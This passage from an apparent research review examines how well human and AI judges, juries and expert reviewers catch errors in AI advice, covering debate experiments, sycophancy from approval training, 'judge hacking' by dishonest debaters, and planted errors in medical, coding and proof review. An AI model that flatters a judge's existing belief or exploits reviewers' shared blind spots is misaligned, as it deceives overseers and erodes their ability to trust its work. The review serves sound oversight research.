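The second condition is that the judge has to check what the critic says. In the successful pairings, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves. When gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model, was the judge, it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, and otherwise summarised what each side had said. A critic can therefore make a judge less careful. In all five pairings, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the results can't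 show how much each one matters.

The researchers' main measure was macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers. A reader of Elasky and colleagues' online write-up objected that the measure could make debate look better just because the judge approved fewer answers. That concern is reasonable. If half the answers are right, approving 50% of them at random gives a macro-F1 of 0.50, while approving 90% at random gives about 0.40. But these judges didn't reject more right answers, as they would have if they had only become stricter, so at least part of the improvement looks real.

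The same reader argued that a critic who is free to agree is closer to an assistant grader than to an opponent. This is a good description. The critic was trying to be right, so the study provides limited evidence about persuasion and doesn't show what would happen if the critic tried to mislead. It does suggest a simpler way to help a judge, because a single critique helped as much as a full debate with rebuttals. Gould and colleagues' finding that optimising the critic added little also supports a simpler approach.

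Even with a capable critic, the effect of debate depends heavily on the judge. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

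## Judges who already hold a belief

The experiments with QuALITY stories largely kept judges' opinions out of the results, because judges had no prior views about the fictional events. People who evaluate answers about the real world often have an opinion on the subject already, or believe that the AI is usually right. Either belief changes what an adviser has to do to win their approval.

### Opposing views on COVID-19

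Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged the truth of claims that had been checked against scientific papers. A general view of COVID-19 isn't enough to judge such claims correctly. For example, someone who believes masks work may still wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

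GPT-4o, released in 2024, played the advisers and could cite reference sources. Judges gave a first answer, questioned the advisers over three rounds and then answered again. As in earlier studies, consultants defended the right answer about half the time. The researchers kept 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy in consultancy, before → after | Accuracy in debate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
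| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

After the sessions, mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). Sceptical judges were about 5 points more accurate with debate, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.2). Each person judged several claims, so the results are less certain than if 448 people had judged one claim each.

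Consultancy also left judges badly overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. This score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and always stating 50% would score 0.25.

### Agreeing with a judge or changing their mind

Judges who started with the right answer gave it up in 71 of 140 sessions (51%) when the consultant was wrong. The rate was 61% among mainstream judges and 39% among sceptics. Sceptics may have switched less often because people who distrust official advice also distrust an AI adviser, but the study didn't test this.

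Rahman and colleagues also report what happened when the consultant defended the answer the judge already held. The table restates their results as the share of right answers that judges accepted (h in the approval identity) and the share of wrong answers they accepted (f).

| Judge's first answer | Right answers accepted (h) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | h − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the consultant's | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
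| Opposite to the consultant's | 75% | 51% | 24 points |

Suppose training rewards an adviser for approval, and the adviser can tell what the judge believes, perhaps from the wording of the question. If the judge is right, agreeing is both the honest answer and the best way to win approval. If the judge is wrong, agreeing wins approval 81% of the time, while correcting the judge wins it 75% of the time and takes a better argument.

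About 61% of these judges started with the right answer. At the rates in the table, an adviser that always agreed with the judge would win approval in 86% of sessions but be right in only 61%. An adviser that always gave the right answer would win approval in 84%. The two-point gap could easily be chance, but training would favour the honest adviser only if it won clearly more approval. Training on approval can therefore produce sycophancy even when judges are quite willing to change their minds.

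Agreeing with a mistaken judge also does harm that is harder to measure, because confirming a false belief leaves accuracy unchanged, while overturning a correct one lowers it. When consultants agreed with judges' first answers, accuracy rose only slightly, from 60.0% to 61.3%. But mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became 20 points more confident on average, compared with 10 points in debates.

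In consultancies, judges were more likely to abandon a correct belief if they held it weakly. Of those who started with the right answer but less than 40% confidence, 41% switched to the wrong one, compared with 27% of those with at least 70% confidence. In debates, the figures were 12% and 13%. An opposing debater therefore seems to protect unsure judges most, because it gives them reasons to keep a correct belief that they couldn't have defended themselves.

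### Beliefs about unfamiliar subjects

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported a test on less familiar topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, and sorted participants by whether their general belief about one of them was true or false.

For example, a participant might believe that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. That participant was then asked whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. A false general belief makes the false answer sound more likely. Participants chose an answer, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and usually answered the same question again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and consultants.

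The study reports 507 participants across five experiments. The results imply the following numbers in each condition, which add up to 493.

| Condition | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 62.2% |
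| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 57.1% |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant (p = 0.028), the only significant change in accuracy in the table. But the final accuracy might still be no better than guessing between two answers, which gives 50%, because the margin of error with 92 people is about 10 points. A developer who trained a model on these verdicts would reward the wrong answer about four times in ten.

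Debate's advantage over consultancy is also uncertain. Final accuracy was 9 points higher with debate, with a margin of error of about 15. Accuracy also improved by about 19 points more with debate, with a margin of 17, but this is partly because the debate group started low.

The pattern of changed answers is better evidence. In debates, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. In consultancies, 16 of the 39 who started out wrong switched to the right answer, and 18 of the 41 who started out right switched to the wrong one. The consultant changed people's answers about equally in both directions, and the judges' average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

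These counts also suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 was very persuasive when it was wrong. If about half of the 41 people who started out right had a wrong consultant, and only wrong consultants led people away from the right answer, then nearly nine in ten of that half abandoned the right answer. The figure for GPT-4o in the COVID-19 study was 51%. Claude Opus 4.5 is a stronger model, but its judges also knew less about the subject, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

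Debate didn't remove the effect of the starting belief. Among people with a false general belief, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% before the debate to 44% after it. Among people with a true general belief, it rose from 62% to 70%. With fewer than 50 people in each group, neither rise was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% accuracy in debates, but they had verified quotations. In this study, participants had to promise not to look anything up, so when debaters contradicted each other about a fact, participants could only judge by who sounded right. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater cited the Concorde's passenger service, while the other argued that a country can't ban something that doesn't exist.

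The gold labels may also have some errors. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no subject experts checked them. For example, the general statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs is labeled true, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### Checking an answer after seeing it

Evaluators may also start with a belief about the adviser. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to check answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Each person checked answers to 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told them that the answers were right most of the time but not always, and 75% were in fact right.

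For each question, participants stated their initial confidence, read the AI's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Final accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, about what participants would have achieved by accepting every answer.

Participants' research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people who found support for any part of the AI's explanation may have counted it as support for the conclusion. The effect also appeared among participants who received $15 for each correct answer.

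Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. If a tempting wrong answer has real support online, an unbiased researcher would also grow more confident in it. Leaning towards a source that is right three times out of four is also sensible. In a cleaner test, some people would see the right answer and others the wrong one before researching the same question.

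Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. But their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 for people who saw the answer without the list. Two of the ten did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two did worse than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the AI's answers may have led people to the same verdicts, and so to the same mistakes.

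Having judges first read arguments for both answers may be a partial remedy. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5, an older model, about similar topics. On average, the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. They ended up right 71% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both answers, and they did better than the others on questions the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall.

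Prior knowledge can also help an evaluator. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that many succeeded by relying on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

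### What a panel adds

If judges make different mistakes, a vote can cancel some of them out. When three judges are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

P = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.6, this gives about 65%. But at p = 0.43 it gives only 40%, because voting amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by combining verdicts they had already collected. They sorted 216 judges from three of their experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. With simple majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes were given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study.

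Most of that rise came from the debate rather than the vote. Across the three experiments that supplied the judges, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after the debate. The formula gives 63% for three independent judges with that accuracy, close to the 62.5% observed. Weighting by confidence produced the right answer in only two more groups than simple voting, so its advantage could easily be due to chance.

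The result also depended heavily on what most of the group already believed, because voting can't correct an error that most members share. With weighted voting, groups were right 86% of the time after the debate when most members held a true general belief, and 44% of the time when most held a false one.

Discussion didn't help either. People who talked for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate went from 63.0% to 62.2% accuracy, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

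### Shared errors and mixed juries

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for how shared errors limit a panel. If K judges each have an error rate ε and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is

ε(1 − ε)/K · [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If judges' errors are uncorrelated, using three judges cuts the variance to a third of a single judge's. At a correlation of 0.5, three judges are equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones, seven to 1.75, and no number to more than two. In the study, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top models made mostly the same mistakes.

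Shared errors are a bigger problem when an adviser is trying to exploit them, according to Carro and colleagues' account of *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026). If a judge errs systematically, a dishonest debater can win by steering towards that error. A jury with varied weaknesses might reduce the risk, since an argument that exploits one member's bias may fail with the others. A jury of similar members would not offer this protection, however large. Voudouris and colleagues also raise the possibility of juries that combine people and AI models.

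Carro and colleagues' results give this idea some support, but only for AI judges. They used instructions to give models true or false beliefs, and had panels of seven discuss each debate. In panels that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% (p = 0.006). In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be due to chance.

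The difference lay partly in how often outnumbered members changed their answers. In the uniform panels, outnumbered members who were right changed their answer 17% of the time, while those who were wrong changed theirs only 9% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11% and 28%. The researchers varied the models and the personas together, so they can't say which kind of variety helped. They also didn't test voting in mixed panels.

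The evidence for combining people with AI models is weaker. In the experiment where people discussed the debate with two models, their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which was not a significant increase. The discussion also resembled a second debate more than a jury, because each model was assigned a different answer to argue for and didn't reach its own verdict.

Voudouris and colleagues argue that a jury should be evaluated by how it handles the worst argument a dishonest debater could find, not by its average performance. Carro and colleagues' debaters defended fixed statements and were not trained against the panels, so their study measures only average performance. Zhou's experiment with mathematics problems gives a reason for caution, because training against a single AI judge also produced more wrong answers that fooled both that judge and two outside models.

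## How well expert reviewers catch errors in AI-written work

Most evaluators in the experiments so far were students, freelancers or online participants, and many judged subjects they knew little about. Important AI-written work would more often go to reviewers with relevant training. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more skilled evaluators would have caught more errors.

Other researchers have measured how often programmers, physicians, mathematicians and scientists miss errors. None of these studies compared a model's outputs before and after training on approval, so they don't show whether RLHF makes skilled reviewers miss more errors.

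### Programmers checking AI-written assertions

An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error when the condition is false. AI-written assertions could save programmers time, because checking one line about what a function should return is quicker than reading the whole function. This works only if programmers can recognise a wrong assertion.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. Each judged ten assertions about short functions, taking a little over two minutes per assertion. Half the assertions were wrong, meaning they would raise an error on some correct output. The programmers saw the function and a description of its purpose, and could assume the function itself worked.

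The reviewers accepted 73.9% of the right assertions and 51.0% of the wrong ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether their verdict was right or wrong, so nobody could have used it to decide which verdicts to recheck.

The most deceptive assertion checked a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The assertion computed the answer separately but did not remove repeats from the first list. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returned [1], but the assertion required [1, 1] and raised an error. About 90% of the programmers who saw this assertion accepted it. To catch the mistake, they had to think of an input with a repeated number.

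The programmers also erred by being too strict. About 82% rejected the correct assertion for a function about matching parentheses. These rates are rough because only about 14 people judged each assertion, but they suggest that reviewers' accuracy depends a good deal on the kind of error.

Programmers took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. The extra time may have come after they noticed a problem, so this difference doesn't show that slowing down would help reviewers catch more errors. The researchers also asked ten other programmers to think aloud as they worked. These programmers rejected an assertion in 29 cases. In 18 of those, they worked through an example that would make the assertion fail, and in 14 of the 18 they did so to confirm a suspicion they already had. They had less reason to look for such an example if a wrong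 assertion raised no suspicion.

Neither programming experience nor expertise in Python predicted reviewers' accuracy. Some assertions came with an AI-written comment in plain English, but even comments that described the assertion exactly did not significantly improve accuracy. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment, and confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. Accuracy with these incomplete comments was significantly lower than with exact comments, but not significantly lower than with no comment.

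The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and the researchers picked functions for which a model had written a plausible but wrong assertion. The participants earned only a $12 gift card for up to an hour's work. Programmers reviewing code they will have to maintain might try harder, but they would have to check much longer programs.

Criticism from an AI model may help reviewers more than an explanation does, probably because it gives them a particular place to look, while an explanation describes what the code is supposed to do. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise AI-written code. It caught more bugs than paid contractors did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, with fewer false alarms.

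### Physicians given wrong advice

Medical researchers can show physicians a wrong recommendation for a case with a known diagnosis and count how often they follow it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, a net gain of about 87 correct answers out of 736.

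The advice helped overall, but when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer about 35% of the time, with a margin of error from 22% to 49%. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, lay judges gave up right answers 51% of the time when the consultant was wrong, although those consultants were deliberately arguing for the wrong side.

Citations made a large difference.

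| Model's advice | Physician was wrong and adopted right advice | Physician was right and adopted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 8% |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 65% |

Physicians followed advice more often when it had a citation, but they were also less selective. The gap between the two columns is 26 points without a citation and 12 points with one. The citations may not explain the whole change, because the columns cover different cases and cited answers may have differed from uncited ones in other ways. Still, the pattern resembles what Wen and colleagues saw in their readers, who trusted quotations that didn't support the answer.

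In another trial, researchers planted the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied physicians trained to use language models and evaluate their output. Veeva, a website that copies trial registrations, lists 44 participants, all licensed in Pakistan. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained errors. According to the registration copied by MedPath, these errors were subtle, but trained doctors should be able to identify them.

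The newsletter AI-Rx reports average scores of 73.3% for physicians who received the flawed recommendations and 84.9% for the others. It gives the drop as 14 points rather than 11.6, which may reflect a statistical adjustment. If the flawed recommendations did not lower scores on the three cases without errors, the physicians scored about 23 points lower on the cases with errors. A newsletter is a weak source for a medical trial, but a drop like this is consistent with the other studies.

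*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so testing them only with a reliable system would have missed the main benefit of experience.

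*AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the recommendations came with visual explanations. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check.

Reviewers who agree with a wrong AI may have made the same mistake without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI assistance. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them, or 78%. In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist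 had switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

The AI therefore rarely led these pathologists to abandon a correct diagnosis. That is reassuring about the risk of being persuaded by the AI, but less so about experts' ability to review its work, because the pathologists were least able to catch errors in the cases where the AI made them. Without help, they were wrong in at least 81 of the 120 cases that the AI got wrong.

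### Mathematicians who find false steps

Mathematicians grading AI-written proofs provide the best evidence that experts can catch convincing errors. Proofs are unusually easy to review, because everything the reader needs should be in the proof or in a published work it cites.

Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected 77 research-level problems from mathematicians for *IMProofBench*. The mathematicians then graded models' proofs for the problems they had contributed, on a scale from 0 to 3. They usually had their own solution to compare with, and they didn't know which model had written each proof. In a later version of the results, GPT-5.4 did best, completely solving 49% of the problems.

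Many of the errors the graders caught were hard to spot. Models often made a single false claim or added one simplifying assumption and presented it confidently, for instance as a "well-known result". Sometimes several models took the same false shortcut, so a reader could mistake their agreement for confirmation. Models almost never reported being stuck. Schmitt and colleagues found no evidence that the models knowingly concealed their mistakes.

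*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some PhD-level training, spent over 1,000 hours grading them, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

The researchers then gave the same proofs to seven AI judges. GPT-5.2 Pro, the most reliable, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. The experts objected to missing assumptions and broken chains of reasoning, while the AI judges often gave credit for a persuasive structure. Many errors therefore fooled an AI judge but not a mathematician with enough time, which is some reason to doubt that the errors a model learns when trained against an AI judge would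 fool experts equally often.

Much of this difference does not show in the overall pass rate, because DeepSeek-V3's two kinds of error partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed, so its overall pass rate was 72.2%, close to the experts' 67.7%.

### Researchers who had already done the work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference.

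The reviewers rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success. The other found the methods bizarre and suspected that the agent had chosen its results after the fact.

These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, more preparation than almost any reviewer has. They also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Two rejections are too few to show how often such reviewers miss errors, since a reviewer who accepted half of all bad papers would still reject two in a row a quarter of the time.

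The papers weren't very persuasive either. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same problems as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results, and the agents tended to abandon attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The experts therefore caught poor research by agents that weren't trying to hide its faults. A model trained to win reviewers' approval might write papers with faults that are harder to find.

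### The errors that nobody counts

The mathematicians' false positive rate is unknown because Gonzalez and colleagues use the experts' verdicts as the gold labels. If both graders miss an error, the proof counts as correct, since the third expert only resolves disagreements. Schmitt and colleagues' study has the same problem, as do most studies that rely on expert graders.

Schmitt and colleagues had several mathematicians grade the same solutions, which gives some idea of how reliable the verdicts are. Pairs of graders gave exactly the same score 56.2% of the time and came within one point 89.6% of the time, though two people picking scores from 0 to 3 at random would come within one point 62.5% of the time. Graders agreed only 66.7% of the time on whether the reasoning contained a logical error.

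Some of the disagreement arose when the second grader of a solution failed it because they didn't know that a result it cited was real. The same lack of knowledge could lead a more trusting grader to accept an invented result. The problem's author is less likely to make either mistake, but most reviewers didn't write the problem.

Two graders' verdicts can also give an estimate of what both missed. Let B be the number of flawed proofs that both graders catch, and D the number that only one catches. If each grader independently catches a share c of the flawed proofs, then

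c = 2B / (2B + D)

and both graders miss a share (1 − c)². If they both catch 64 flawed proofs and only one catches another 32, then c is 0.8 and they have probably missed about four more. This assumes that all the errors are equally easy to find. If some are hard for everyone, the graders will have missed more than the formula implies, and these are the errors that training on approval could make more common.

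Planting errors avoids this assumption. The study of physicians used planted errors, and Kaufman and Murali knew which assertions were wrong. Mathematicians could add a false step to a correct proof, although planted errors may be easier or harder to find than a model's own.

Scientists' reviews of research papers suggest that a single reviewer leaves out many points that another would raise. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. A second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points that the first had raised. Many of the points the second reviewer left out were suggestions or matters of taste, so reviewers don't necessarily miss three-quarters of errors. But if one reviewer raises no objection, that is only weak evidence that the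 work is sound.

### Expert persuaders and ordinary listeners

In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was better than human experts at changing people's minds. The current version of the paper covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In three of the experiments, these people rated their agreement with a political position before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI. The fourth experiment measured donations to charity. The AI moved people's political views 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance.

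The experts in this study were the persuaders, and the listeners were ordinary survey participants. Nobody asked the listeners to look for errors, and there was no right answer for them to find. The result therefore doesn't show that an AI would get a false claim past an expert reviewer. The AI's advantage was also smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

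The AI's success seems to have depended on how many claims it made. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the listeners could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A reviewer with limited time has a similar problem with a long document, because every extra claim leaves less time to check the others. Unlike these listeners, though, a reviewer can refuse to approve a claim until someone has checked it.

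### What an approval is worth

A person relying on a review wants to know how likely an approved answer is to be correct. By the approval identity, this is the share of outputs that are correct and accepted, divided by the share that are accepted:

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The first two rows below use the false positive rates of readers in Wen and colleagues' study, before and after the model was trained with the task-specific reward. Both rows also use an assumed 80% acceptance rate for right answers. The last row uses the rates that Kaufman and Murali measured.

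| Reviewer | Approved answers that are correct, p = 0.5 | Approved answers that are correct, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0.8, f = 0.41 | 66% | 95% |
| h = 0.8, f = 0.651 | 55% | 92% |
| Programmers judging assertions (h = 0.739, f = 0.51) | 59% | 93% |

In the second row, 90% of the answers were correct before review, so most approved answers would be correct even if the reviewer were poor at catching errors. Approval therefore adds little. The effect of review is easier to see in odds. An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by h/f, which is 1.95 in the first row, 1.23 in the second and 1.45 in the third. A factor of 1 would mean that approval carried no information.

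The fall from 95% to 92% means that the number of wrong answers in every 1,000 approved rises from 54 to 83, an increase of more than half. Whether this matters depends on how much harm one wrong answer does.

### Reviewers who miss the same errors

An organisation can ask several experts to review the same work and approve it only if they all accept it. Suppose three reviewers each accept 30% of wrong answers. All three will accept a wrong answer 2.7% of the time (0.3³) if their errors are independent, but 30% of the time, as often as a single reviewer, if they always make the same errors.

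Real reviewers fall somewhere in between. A simple model is that on a share ρ of the answers all three reach the same verdict, and on the rest they judge independently. The correlation between any two reviewers' errors is then ρ, and they all accept a wrong answer with probability

0.3ρ + 0.027(1 − ρ)

The table also assumes that each reviewer accepts 80% of right answers, with the same correlation, and that half of the answers are right.

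| Correlation, ρ | Wrong answers that all three accept | Right answers that all three accept | Approved answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 51% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 8.2% | 57% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 16.4% | 66% | 80% |
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 73% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 triples the number of wrong answers that pass review. Requiring three independent reviewers to agree would also reject almost half of the right answers. An organisation that can't accept losing that many might let the reviewers discuss their objections, but then their verdicts would no longer be independent.

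Zhou's three AI judges often made the same errors. Before training, all three accepted the same wrong answer 44% of the time, compared with about 24% if their errors had been independent.

The evidence is mixed on whether a second human expert would catch errors the first missed. Kim and colleagues found that human reviewers raised quite different points, which suggests that a second person would often notice something new. AI reviewers overlapped much more (21.0% on one measure, compared with 3.1% for human reviewers), so adding AI reviewers would probably bring in fewer new objections than adding people. But people with similar training can share assumptions, and in the lung pathology trial, people and an AI found some of the same cases difficult. Showing every reviewer the same persuasive explanation could also make their errors more alike.

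### How reviewing a safety case differs

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them for regulators. A developer could write one for an AI system, and an AI could draft parts of it. Expert reviewers would then decide whether to accept the argument, under conditions very different from those in the experiments.

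| Condition | Experiments with experts | Review of a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About two minutes per assertion, roughly 45 minutes per proof | Possibly weeks or months, but for a much longer argument |
| Tools | Often only the material on the screen | Could include new tests, specialist software and AI critics |
| Access to evidence | Usually complete for proofs and assertions | Depends on what the developer discloses |
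| Freedom to question | Usually little or none | Reviewers can ask for answers and further tests |
| A right answer | Known to the researchers, or approximated by expert verdicts | Nobody may know it until the system fails |

More time and better tools should help reviewers, but a safety case also gives them more to check. Suppose an argument needs 20 claims to be true, and reviewers have approved all of them. If each approved claim has a 94.6% chance of being correct (the unrounded figure for the first row of the earlier table with p = 0.9), the chance that all 20 are correct is about 33%. With the higher false positive rate in the second row, each claim has a 91.7% chance of being correct, and the chance for all 20 is about 18%. This calculation treats the claims as independent, and a good safety case would have several lines of evidence so that one false claim doesn't invalidate the whole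 argument. But small differences in a reviewer's error rate matter much more when many claims have to be right.

Access to evidence may matter more than time. A mathematician can find a false step because it is in the proof, but a reviewer who checks every sentence of a safety case would still miss a failed test that the developer left out. Human judges had the same problem in the consultancy experiments. Reviewers of a safety case would do better if they could inspect the developer's records and run their own tests, because they wouldn't have to rely on the developer to disclose unfavorable evidence.

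Reviewers also have difficulty learning how accurate they are when there is no known answer to check against. A radiologist can eventually compare a reading with a biopsy, and a programmer can run the code. If reviewers approve an unsafe AI system, they may see no sign of the mistake for a long time, and the lack of failures so far may be luck. Organisations could measure how often their reviewers approve flawed work (the false positive rate) by planting errors in practice cases, including cases with evidence left out.
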